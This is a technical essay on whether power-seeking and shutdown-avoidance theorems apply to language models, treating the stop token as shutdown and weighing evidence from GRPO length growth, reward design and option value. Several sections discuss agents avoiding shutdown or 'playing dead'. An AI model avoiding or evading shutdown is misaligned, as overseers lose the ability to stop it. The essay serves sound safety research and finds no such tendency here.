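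The count of strings still holds under the bandit argument, because the count concerns which strings remain reachable from a prefix, while the argument concerns how training assigns credit. Training can also favour a useful early token even if it credits all the tokens in a successful response equally. For example, if responses that begin with "4 ×" succeed 60% of the time and other responses 40%, then "4 ×" receives positive credit on average. Training could therefore reinforce a token because it leaves good continuations open, without measuring which continuations remain open.

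### Why responses grow during training

Samineni and colleagues reject DeepSeek's view that responses grow longer because the model learns habits such as checking and backtracking. They attribute the growth to even credit combined with GRPO's division by response length. In the group with one correct response, each token of an incorrect response receives a weight of about −0.0058 if the response has 100 tokens, and about −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long incorrect response less than each token of a short one. Among correct responses, the same division favours shorter ones.

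The evidence comes from Countdown, with the 1.5B model and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Under GRPO, correct responses became only slightly longer. Incorrect responses first became shorter and then much longer, even as their number fell. The filtered method behaved similarly when it used both correct and incorrect responses, but lengths stayed about the same when it used only correct ones.

One could object that the questions a model still gets wrong late in training are the hard ones, which may need longer attempts anyway. Lengths stayed stable when a model was trained on correct responses, which is evidence against this objection. It isn't decisive, because that model solved fewer puzzles and so failed on a different mix of them.

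In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) separate the two suspected causes. They show that giving every token the same advantage follows from the standard mathematics of policy training, but dividing by response length does not. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, still gives every token the same advantage but no longer divides by length or by the standard deviation. When they used it to train a Qwen2.5-1.5B model on competition mathematics, responses still became longer as rewards rose, but without the runaway growth seen under GRPO. Incorrect responses to test questions were also much shorter. Giving every token the same advantage therefore does not by itself explain the runaway growth. Longer reasoning may explain the growth that remains.

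Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute this account of the division because a longer response also adds terms to the sum being divided. They focus instead on the stop token. If an incorrect response has a negative advantage, GRPO can reduce the loss by making the final stop token less likely.

But the same response also contains many ordinary tokens, and making those less likely makes stopping relatively more likely at each of their positions. Han and colleagues account for both effects in a version of GRPO that averages the loss over all the tokens in a group instead of within each response. The net pressure on length is then proportional to the average length of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones, so this version lengthens responses only if the correct attempts at the same question tend to be longer.

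Data from Fatemi and colleagues do not show how often this condition holds. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519, which seems to suggest that the condition rarely holds. But GRPO compares responses to the same question, and these averages mix easy and hard questions. A model may answer easy questions briefly and correctly and hard ones at length and wrongly, even if longer attempts at any given question succeed more often.

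Fatemi and colleagues also ran an experiment in which longer reasoning could not have helped. They used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how well a response is going, to train a model on only four problems, all of which it consistently failed to solve. Every response received a reward of −0.5, yet responses grew longer and the loss fell as they grew. Their analysis shows that this happens because, at PPO's common settings, the loss from a negative final reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T for a response of T tokens. GRPO does not encourage longer responses when every response fails, because all the advantages are then zero.

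Changing how credit is assigned can also make responses longer without improving results. *Cliff* uses a stronger model to find the first mistake in each incorrect response, and treats the tokens before it more leniently. The trained model averaged 1,506 tokens per response and 65.66% accuracy with no extra credit for those tokens, compared with 1,959 tokens and 63.98% with full credit. Han and colleagues attribute the extra length to an incentive to extend the correct opening before attempting the difficult steps.

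Other findings fit the view that length helps. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that response length and the use of words associated with reasoning both increased more on hard problems than on easy ones. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that longer outputs allow deeper exploration and may partly explain why some ways of choosing training questions work better. It also notes that models tend to write excessively long responses to questions they cannot solve. According to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), extended reasoning improves performance on challenging tasks, but some studies find that forcing a model to reason for longer can lower its accuracy.

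Usefulness is a weaker explanation for the growth in response length on easy questions. *Anti-Length Shift* also found this growth on questions that the model already answered correctly every time, where GRPO's advantages are zero. Those questions could not have caused the growth, so it must have spread from training on others. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, calls a similar pattern "length inertia" and attributes it to a loss that gives longer responses more total weight. That explanation is incomplete, since the extra weight also strengthens the penalty on long incorrect responses. A habit learned on hard questions and carried over to easy ones would explain the growth in both cases.

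A model can improve without writing much longer responses, at least outside mathematics. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training a Qwen3-8B model for chat quality with GRPO doubled its average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version with rescaled rewards raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average response grew only to 1,178 tokens.

On this evidence, some of the growth comes from the loss function, some probably from reasoning that improves accuracy, and some from habits that spread to questions where they serve no purpose. None of these causes involves how many strings remain reachable if the model continues, so the growth is not evidence that models learn to avoid the stop token in order to preserve options.

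### Whether stopping counts as a safe state

Gunter and colleagues study whether an agent that does not avoid shutdown still does not avoid it when its environment changes slightly. They represent shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave once it enters them. The person building the model chooses this set, which might include states in which the agent has switched itself off or handed control to humans for the rest of the run.

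The state after the stop token meets the formal definition of safe because no token can follow it. Gunter and colleagues also allow a new run to start after a shutdown, much as a new prompt follows a finished response. But a model could meet this definition by writing harmful instructions and then stopping. If reaching the length limit also counts as safe, every policy is safe with probability 1. If only the stop token counts, the theorem covers a weak kind of safety, since it concerns only the probability that the model finishes before the software cuts it off.

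For language models, they take the states to be the model's internal numerical representations of its input, together with facts about the world that the model does not see. The actions are tokens, and the policy is the model itself, with its parameters fixed. No reward function is needed. They prove that under a small enough change in the environment, the probability of eventually reaching a safe state can jump upwards but can fall only gradually. The fall per unit of change is less than

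1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of safe states,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among states that can still lead to safety. It approaches 1 when the agent may wander among them for a long time.

No prefix recurs in the token tree, so λ is 0. With a single safe state, the probability of stopping can then fall by at most twice the size of the change. But the measure of that size multiplies any shift in the model's internal representations by the total number of states. With 50,000 ordinary tokens and a limit of 4,096, the number of states has more than 19,000 digits, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a reworded prompt. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for practical use.

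They also study agents whose policies are close to optimal for a known reward function. If all such policies reach safety within an expected N steps, then after a small enough change all sufficiently good policies still do so within N + 1. The exception is what they call "playing dead", where a tiny change can add a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can escape. Near-optimal policies may then never shut down. This can't happen with the stop token, because the software that generates text draws no more tokens once the model has written it.

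The theorem for language models is compatible with the count of strings. The count concerns what would be optimal under many different rewards, while the theorem describes one fixed model as its surroundings change slightly. Neither covers reinforcement learning itself, which changes the model's probability of stopping. Gunter and colleagues suggest that future work compare a model before and after fine-tuning, measuring the change with the divergence that training often penalises.

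## Deciding what the reward can see: whole strings, final answers or a smaller state

In the counts so far, a reward can depend on any difference between two strings. An outcome reward doesn't depend on most of those differences. In 2021, Alex Turner, lead author on the POWER theorems, and a commenter named Ofer argued over whether such differences should count.

### A log that nobody reads

Both accepted that branches tie in a regular tree, where every state has the same number of successors. Ofer then observed that adding a log of the agent's actions to the state turns any environment into such a tree. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, although nothing else about the environment has changed. In one version of the example, a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. Ofer found it absurd that a thesis about intelligent agents should stop applying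 because of such a log.

Turner accepted the construction and agreed that most goals over the enlarged states favour no particular action. But a reward function from the original environment still works after the log is added, because it gives the same reward whatever the log contains. These functions form a highly structured class among all those that the enlarged states allow, and agents that are optimal for them avoid shutdown exactly as often as before. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears only for unstructured goals, where reward can depend on the log as freely as on anything else.

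We can test both positions on the two-button machine described earlier, whose display goes blank for good if the first press is left. The agent again presses three times, and its reward depends only on the final state. The last column gives the chance that right is the better first press if each final state has an independent random value.

| What distinguishes the final states | After left | After right | Chance that right is better |
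|---|---|---|---|
| The display | 1 state | 2 states | 2/3 |
| The display and a log of every press | 4 states | 4 states | 1/2 |
| The display and a log that ends when the display goes blank | 1 state | 4 states | 4/5 |

A goal from the first row assigns the same value to all four logs that can accompany a blank display, so the chance stays at 2/3 with or without a log. It falls to 1/2 only when each log has its own value.

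How much a log affects what most goals favour depends on how strongly the reward depends on the log. Ofer objected that the log should not affect this because it is a tiny part of the world. Suppose the values of the three displays are uniform between 0 and 1, and the log adds at most 0.01. The log can then change which first press is better only if the best results of the two presses differ by less than 0.01, which happens about 2% of the time. If the reward is instead random over all final states, almost all of its variation comes from the log, because after 50 presses the display has three possible contents and the log has about 1.1 quadrillion.

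Ofer also asked how a log differs from a security camera in a room with a robot. Turner replied that a destroyed robot can no longer influence what the camera records, whereas the log keeps recording an agent's choices even when they affect nothing else. The third row corresponds to the camera, and the tendency there is stronger than with no log. Ofer answered that the robot might be stuck in a box rather than destroyed, with its choices still recorded, which restores the tie. A prefix resembles the full log during the response, but resembles the camera after the stop token because the software draws no more tokens.

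### Whether simple goals settle the dispute

Ofer also suggested giving more weight to reward functions with short descriptions, because an AI system seems likelier to have a simple goal than one that only a gigantic table could specify. In the usual version, a function that takes K bits to describe has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ.

Turner doubted that this would help, since some goals that depend on the log are also simple, such as a reward of 1 if the log begins with "left, left" and 0 otherwise. Ofer replied that such goals are rare. With n presses there are 2ⁿ possible logs, and a typical assignment of 1 or 0 to each takes about 2ⁿ bits to describe.

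Neither argument shows how much total weight simple goals of this kind have, but these goals may largely cancel out. A reward for starting with left has a mirror image, a reward for starting with right, and the two descriptions are about equally long. Suppose the goals that use the log balance in this way, while those that ignore it favour right with a chance of 2/3. The overall chance of right is then between 1/2 and 2/3, or 7/12 if each kind has half the weight, so Ofer's intuition would still hold in a weaker form.

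Favouring simple rewards has much less effect when the rewards are defined on token strings. The machine has a display as well as a log, but a prefix contains only the prompt and the log. Swapping the letters in any simple reward on strings of A and B gives an equally simple reward, so A and B still tie, unless the language used to describe the rewards happens to favour one of them.

In a related discussion, a participant proposed, then withdrew, a proof that the theorems' large majorities survive the weighting. It relied on a simple reward that does not favour power having N permuted versions that do, each only slightly longer to describe. But identifying one of the N versions takes about log₂ N more bits, which divides its weight by N and cancels the advantage of having N of them. The description must also include the environment and a search for suitable permutations. If this takes 100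 bits, the argument shows only that the N versions together have at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight.

Turner also denied that analysts can pick whatever states suit their conclusion, arguing that the states are the policy's inputs and the actions are its outputs. One critic replied that this only moves the choice to the design of those inputs and outputs. For a language model, the policy's input is at least known to be all the text so far. But the program that computes the reward has its own input, which is often just the final answer. A claim that "most goals" favour some token is therefore incomplete unless the set of rewards is specified.

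Even when the class of reward functions is stated, the result describes optimal policies, not necessarily the policies that training produces. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an early presentation of the theorems. Turner wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because its picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning was so unrealistic.

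### When only the final answer counts

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the grading program reads only the answer the model writes between two tags at the end. As long as there is room left to write an answer, the model can still give any of the four.

If the four answers have independent rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the best of them averages 4/5. This average is the same whether the model has so far written a careful derivation, a false start or gibberish. Once the model has answered, the average is 1/2. POWER therefore falls only when the model answers, whereas every token reduced it in the three-token strings.

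Under answer-only rewards, no reward function favours one ordinary token over another, because all four answers remain available after either. In the regular tree, two ordinary tokens A and B tied only because the reward functions that favoured A balanced those that favoured B.

Giving one particular answer, such as the second, does close options. If exactly one answer is best, giving the second is optimal under a quarter of the permuted reward functions, while continuing to write is optimal under all of them. Continuing therefore has an advantage of only four to one, compared with a ratio thousands of digits long when every string counted separately. This advantage is not a reason to delay, since writing the best answer immediately is just as good as writing it later.

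The other way to lose options is to run out of tokens. If an answer with its tags takes 20 tokens and the limit is 4,096, all four answers are still available after 4,076 tokens. One more token of working makes all of them impossible. When answers differ in length, the longer ones become impossible first. In the puzzle of making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, with one token per character, "(7-4)\*5+9" needs nine tokens and "4\*9-5-7" needs seven. A model with eight tokens left inside the tags can still write the second solution but not the first.

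Real rewards often depend on slightly more than the answer. For Countdown, *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) gives 1 for a correct response, 0.1 for an incorrect one in the proper format, and 0 otherwise. A wrong guess is then worth more than no answer, which makes running out of tokens before answering slightly worse than before. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives partial reward for each step of a reference solution that the response reaches. The accumulated reward never falls, so a detour doesn't undo earlier progress, but it uses tokens that the remaining steps may need. Some training methods also subtract a penalty for diverging from the reference model. This penalty depends on the probability of every token, so the total reward no longer depends on the answer alone.

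### Why an optimal policy would not reason

For the puzzle above, a policy that outputs only "4\*7+5-9" receives a reward of 1, and so does a policy that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before giving the same answer. With an answer-only reward and no discounting, both are optimal, so an optimal policy may or may not write a chain of thought.

Any per-token penalty breaks this tie in favour of answering at once. At 0.0001 per token, the 3,000 tokens of reasoning lower the return from about 1 to about 0.7. Discounting has the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a reward that arrives 1,000 tokens later is worth 37% as much.

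This is an odd result for a theory of reasoning, but it follows from how the theorems define "optimal". The optimal policy already incorporates the solution to every puzzle, so nothing it could write would improve its answer. Written steps can help a model that has not yet computed the answer, because they can change which answer it gives, but the theorems don't cover that benefit.

### Countdown as numbers and as text

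Countdown also has a natural description whose state is much smaller than the text. *LLM-First Search* (2025) treats the puzzle as a decision process in which each action combines two of the remaining numbers into one. The state contains the target, the remaining numbers, the operations so far and the available actions. The list of operations is a log in Ofer's sense. Because of it, different routes to the same numbers lead to different states, although a reward for reaching the target does not depend on the list.

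Suppose the state is just the numbers left, the target is 24, and each number must appear exactly once. From 4, 5, 7 and 9, the opening 4 + 5 leaves 9, 7 and 9, and no combination of these gives 24. The opening 4 × 7 leaves 28, 5 and 9, and 28 + 5 − 9 = 24. There are 18 ways to open by adding, subtracting or multiplying two of the numbers. Only five keep 24 within reach:

- 4 × 7
- 4 × 9
- 5 + 7
- 7 − 4
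- 9 − 5

The other 13 make the puzzle unsolvable immediately, because each move uses up two numbers and no later move brings them back. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) uses a looser rule, that each number may appear at most once, but 4 + 5 is still a dead end.

In this description, openings can differ in how many options they preserve even before the target is known. Playing 4 × 7 leaves 28, 5 and 9, while playing 4 + 5 leaves 9, 7 and 9. If every result must be a positive whole number, the first set can produce 19 different final numbers and the second only 13. The number 7 is on both lists, so there are 31 different numbers in total. If exactly one of them earns the reward and each is equally likely, the rewarded number is still reachable with probability 19/31 after 4 × 7 and 13/31 after 4 + 5. An agent therefore has a reason to prefer 4 × 7, because it keeps more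 outcomes available.

If the state is the text, the difference disappears. After "4 + 5 = 9", the model can write "start again" and go on to 4 × 7. An abandoned attempt of 40 tokens uses about 1% of a 4,096-token limit, and nothing else is lost. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a search of this kind, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10. The search tries 2 × 5, which leaves 3 and 10, and finds that neither their sum nor their difference is 10. It then returns to the start, fails with 2 × 3, returns again, and succeeds with 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. The Stream of Search format records the whole search, including the dead ends, as a single sequence of tokens.

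A text response can also include moves that break the puzzle's rules. In an example from *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), a model computes 47 − 27 = 20 and 20 × 10 = 200, then subtracts 47 to get 153, which is illegal because the first step already used 47. The model then writes that it is returning to step 2, subtracts 76 instead and reaches 124, and its final expression is legal. The illegal state is an ordinary prefix in the text but would not exist in the smaller description, and a grader that checks only the final expression ignores it.

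A model can safely start again after a mistake only if the grader ignores the working. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) counts a Countdown response as successful only if it is a valid sequence of equations that reaches the target. The paper also checks whether the two sides of each equation agree, and infers from this that models without planning ability detect only at the end that they cannot reach the target. If the grader requires one unbroken sequence, a bad first equation does as much damage to the written response as to the arithmetic, because starting again would break the sequence.

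Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) combine the two descriptions in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. In their version of Countdown, called ChainSearch, the text lists the remaining numbers after each operation, and a special token, BACK, restores an earlier list. They can therefore label each step exactly, based on whether the target is still reachable without going back. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on such texts.

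In one of their training examples, the task is to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. The search multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, backtracks, and then finds 10 × 50 − 75 = 425. But 425 was still reachable from 450, since 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. Backtracking therefore does not show that the model could no longer reach the target.

Nwadike and colleagues also tested whether simple classifiers could detect correctness from the model's internal activations. The activations contained substantial information about whether the target was still reachable and whether the final answer would be correct. For the final answer, the classifiers' score rose to about 0.94 by the end of the response, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But pushing the activations in the directions associated with correctness did not consistently improve the reasoning. Activations can therefore contain information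 about which options remain without providing a usable way to control what the model does next.

### Training on the board instead of the moves

A smaller state can also serve as the policy's input. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) trained models on three grid puzzles: Sudoku, the box-pushing game Sokoban, and Futoshiki, in which numbers must satisfy inequality signs. One version of the policy received the starting board and the moves so far, a second received only the current board, and a third received all the boards and moves so far. After brief supervised training, all three learned through GRPO with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise.

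The table gives the average percentage of puzzles solved, on puzzles as hard as those in training.

| Model and input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, current board | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |
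| Qwen2.5-3B, boards and moves | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |

The policies given only the current board did best in every column, including against those given the same board plus the full history. Yuan and Xie attribute this to the number of distinct inputs a policy must learn to handle, which grows exponentially with the number of moves when the input is a history. They illustrate this with a combination lock with ten positions and two possible actions at each. The correct action advances the lock, and the wrong one resets it. A small network given the position learned to open the lock within 30,000 steps, while one given the past actions had not opened it after 800,000.

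These gains come from differences in learning rather than in the available options, since the three policies play the same games with the same dead ends and differ only in their inputs. When Yuan and Xie replaced the usual training signal with the exact value of each move, the Qwen3-4B policy given only the moves solved 54.8% of the Futoshiki puzzles, while the one given the board solved 64.8%. Most of the gap on that puzzle therefore seems to come from the difficulty of learning from a single reward at the end.

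Yuan and Xie also excluded chain of thought from the experiment. They required each policy to output only its next move because a model that could reason first tended to predict future boards in its own text. The poor results with move lists are therefore weak evidence about a reasoning model, which can write out the current board whenever it needs to.

### When discarding text discards an option

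Other designs keep the chain of thought but delete older parts of it. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Delethink, which divides the reasoning into chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the software keeps the question and roughly the first 100 and last 4,000 tokens of reasoning, and deletes the rest. The purpose is to save computation, which grows with the square of the text's length. On mathematics problems, with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning in total, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way matched or beat one trained with the full text.

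Delethink keeps the transitions deterministic, but two histories that differ only in deleted text lead to the same state, so the states no longer form a tree and the action log is incomplete. The model can therefore lose information permanently. Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords as a task where they expected this to hurt performance, because the model loses any words it has found but not carried forward. Without special training, two larger models did about as well with Delethink as with the full text on 7-by-7 grids, but worse on 14-by-14 grids.

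Even so, the deletion leaves every answer reachable. A model that has forgotten half a crossword can still write any possible completed grid, provided it has room. Under an answer-only reward, POWER is the same before and after the deletion, because an optimal policy never needed the notes. The deletion does lower the chance that a limited reasoner will find the right grid. The same applies to InftyThink, which Aghajohari and colleagues describe as repeatedly summarising the reasoning so that later steps depend only on the summary.

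A token permanently removes options when it has an effect that the reward depends on and later text can't reverse, such as submitting an answer or making a move in an external game. In Yuan and Xie's calculations, a wrong entry in Sudoku or Futoshiki, or a Sokoban move that makes the puzzle unsolvable, reduces the best achievable return to 0. A model that reasons before each Sokoban move can describe such a push and reject it, using only tokens, but once it makes the push, further reasoning can't move the box back. If the reward depends on the final board, pushes can differ in how many boards they leave reachable, and the theorems can then favour some pushes over others, but the words the model writes while choosing a push remain as interchangeable as before.

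## Finding when it pays to hold back an answer

The transitions are certain, but a trained model, unlike an optimal policy, usually doesn't know which answer will earn the reward. It can reduce that uncertainty by writing out calculations, so reasoning can raise the expected reward. Whether the model also gains by holding back its answer while it reasons depends on how easily it revises what it has written.

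### Acting without knowing which answer is right

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, studied agents that train in some situations and then face new ones. In one example, an agent must name the category of a piece of clothing in a picture. It loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right. During training the agent can learn every label, so the best policy is to give the correct one immediately. But if its first guess at a new picture was wrong, an agent trained with a standard algorithm repeated that guess over and over. Trying the labels from most to least likely would have worked equally well in training and better on new pictures.

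Ghosh and colleagues describe this with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. After training, the agent has a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. Each episode of their epistemic POMDP begins by drawing one MDP, M, at random from this distribution. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s. They prove that if the distribution reflects the agent's evidence correctly, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return in new situations.

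The best policy in an epistemic POMDP generally depends on what has happened earlier in the episode. It can even choose actions that are not optimal in any of the possible MDPs. Suppose a grader accepts only one of two answers, A or B, and each token slightly reduces the reward. If A is right, the best policy is to write A immediately, and likewise for B. Reasoning first is suboptimal in both cases, but it can be the best choice when the right answer is uncertain.

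The comparison with Ghosh and colleagues' agents is incomplete, though, because those agents receive information from outside. A wrong guess about a picture loses a point, and the lost point rules out one label. A model that reasons in text receives no such signal before the end. A Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing by writing, so it would give its most probable answer at once. Reasoning in text helps a real model because the model can't work out the answer in the computation it performs for a single token, even though the prompt determines that answer. One can still use the epistemic POMDP by treating the result of each written calculation as an observation.

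### The Bayes-adaptive account of reflection

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, apply a similar idea to reasoning models, but treat blocks of reasoning tokens as actions instead of single tokens. They prove that a deterministic policy that never backtracks can achieve the highest possible return under ordinary reinforcement learning by memorising the answers to the training questions.

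They also tested this by using GRPO to train a model limited to 32 tokens per response. The model learned to skip the chain of thought and write only the answer. Its accuracy on the training questions eventually matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new questions. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to reason, at least when it sees the same questions repeatedly.

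Zhang and colleagues contrast this with Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which maximises expected return over all the MDPs the agent might be in. In their example, four candidate answers are equally likely. A policy that cannot react to feedback finds the right one with probability 1/4, while a policy that rules out each failed candidate always finds it eventually. With more candidates, the gap grows exponentially in the depth of the search tree.

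The proof assumes that the agent learns its reward on reaching each candidate. A model gets no such feedback from a grader in the middle of a response, so it has to check candidates itself. In Countdown, it can do this in a few tokens by evaluating the expression. When answers are hard to check, elimination may not work at all. *ECHO* (2026) proves a similar exponential gap for agents that act over several turns and receive evidence from their environment. These agents do get outside feedback, but their next state is no longer certain.

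Zhang and colleagues derive a training method called BARL from this account. For each question, BARL samples several responses and treats each final answer as a hypothesis. It then evaluates a block of reasoning under every hypothesis, giving more weight to answers that have high probability under the model and that fit the rewards so far.

They first tested BARL on a toy task with the tokens 0, 1 and 2, in which a policy must write the prompt token three times in a row within 29 steps, just enough to include all 27 possible triplets. The training prompts were 0 and 1, and the test prompt was 2. The policy from standard training memorised 000 and 111 and did badly on the test prompt. The policy trained with BARL switched to a new triplet when the last one earned no reward, and it generalised well.

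The gains on mathematics were much smaller. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four benchmarks. The middle column shows a baseline that also rewards each block for raising the model's probability of the correct answer.

| Model | GRPO | Progress rewards | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

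The middle column is the fairer comparison because BARL also uses progress rewards, and the difference there is only 0.6 or 0.7 points. The difference in token use is larger. With the smallest model, BARL needed up to 39% fewer tokens than the progress baseline and up to 50% fewer than GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also found that the untrained version of this model reflected more often than the BARL version but scored lower. So how often a model writes "let me reconsider" is a poor measure of how much it learns by reconsidering.

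### Option value

The Bayes-adaptive account explains why a model should reason before its final answer, but not why it should avoid writing a provisional answer first. We need an idea from economics to explain that.

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed decisions that are hard to reverse, such as building on wild land. If people may later learn that the land is more valuable in its natural state, leaving it alone for now has an additional value, which economists call option value (or quasi-option value). Waiting has this value only if information arrives after the decision and the early choice is hard to undo.

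Suppose a model writing a chain of thought gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4, and further reasoning would identify the right answer with probability 0.9 in either case. Reasoning first would raise its chance of being right from 0.6, which it would get by answering A now, to 0.9.

The model could also write "the answer is A", keep reasoning, and give its final answer at the end. Let s be its stickiness, the probability that it keeps A even when its reasoning points to B.

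| Right answer | Reasoning points to | Probability | Is the final answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.54 | Yes |
| A | B | 0.06 | Only if the model sticks to A |
| B | B | 0.36 | Only if the model switches to B |
| B | A | 0.04 | No |

The expected score is 0.54 + 0.06s + 0.36(1 − s), which equals 0.9 − 0.3s. Holding the answer back therefore raises the expected score by 0.3s. This gain ranges from 0 for a model that always revises freely (s = 0) to 0.3 for one that never revises (s = 1).

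More generally, if the first guess is right with probability p and the reasoning with probability q, the value of holding back the answer is s(q − p). The two factors match the two conditions from economics: q − p measures how much the model can learn by reasoning, and s measures how hard the early choice is to undo. If q is below p, the value is negative, because the reasoning is less likely to be right than the first guess, which stickiness helps keep in place.

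Holding back an answer may hurt accuracy in practice. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which a model looks at an image and selects one of several statements. Telling a 7-billion-parameter model to answer first and justify its choice afterwards lowered its error score from 0.092 to 0.050. The suggested reason is that reasoning about the wrong statements distorted the choice.

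The formula also assumes that writing A leaves the later reasoning unchanged. If having A in the text lowered the accuracy of that reasoning from 0.9 to 0.8, the final answer's accuracy would fall by 0.1 even with s = 0.

### When answering at once wins

Now suppose we subtract 0.0001 from the score for each token of reasoning. Reasoning for n tokens before answering then scores 0.9 − 0.0001n, so answering at once is better if the reasoning takes more than 3,000 tokens. If the model writes A first and has a stickiness of 0.5, the reasoning can raise its score only to 0.75 before the subtraction, and the limit falls to 1,500 tokens.

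| Strategy | 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A at once | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reason, then answer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Write A, reason, then answer (s = 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The price of tokens determines whether the model should reason at all, but it has almost no effect on whether the model should write the answer A before reasoning, because stating an answer takes only a few tokens.

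An early answer can also protect against running out of tokens. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* reports that, with one 8-billion-parameter model, 3.2% of responses ended before giving an answer when the model reasoned first, and none did when it answered first. If the same share of responses gets cut off in our example and the grader accepts the last answer it finds, holding back scores 0.968 × 0.9, and writing A first scores 0.968 × (0.9 − 0.3s) + 0.032 × 0.6. Writing A first scores higher when s is below about 0.07, so answering early is the better safeguard for a model that revises easily.

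### Why the irreversibility lies in the model

Nothing in the token-level MDP makes "the answer is A" hard to undo. If the grader reads only the final answer, the model can still write "no, B", just as it can abandon a false start in Countdown. An optimal policy would have a stickiness of zero. The 0.3s loss applies only to a model whose later tokens depend too much on its earlier ones.

In some other systems, the generation process cannot change an answer once it is filled in. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in any order, so it can fill in the answer before the reasoning that appears above it. The usual decoding software never changes a filled position. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave three such models arithmetic questions with four options and reserved one position for the answer. In one condition,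 they kept that position blank until about halfway through. In a control condition, they delayed a reasoning token that the model would have filled in at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | Accuracy with no delay | With a reasoning token delayed | With the answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

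This is close to a pure case of option value, because the decoder fixes stickiness at 1 and the only change is when the model must choose. The size of the benefit is specific to this format, in which the models filled in the reserved position much earlier than they settled on answers in ordinary responses.

### How far models stick to what they have written

For ordinary language models, stickiness has to be measured. The cleanest experiments vary only whether the model's earlier answer is in its context. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked for a final answer, usually after giving it advice that supposedly came from another model. They left the first answer in the text in some trials and replaced it with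 "xx" in others.

The model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When advice contradicted the first answer, the model kept that answer 60.8% of the time if it was visible and 15.0% if it was hidden. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep visible answers.

An estimate of 0.6 for s would be too high on this evidence. Some of the advice had a stated accuracy of only 50%, and a model should ignore such advice. Kumaran and colleagues also found that, after opposing advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was 0.30 lower than an ideal Bayesian's when that answer was hidden, and only 0.09 higher when it was visible. Part of the gap between the two conditions therefore comes from the model giving in too easily when its answer was hidden.

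A simpler test avoids this difficulty. The model had to say which of two numbers was even. It always got this right by itself, but in the test the text showed the wrong number as its earlier answer. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, the model corrected the mistake 74.5% of the time and kept the wrong answer in the remaining trials.

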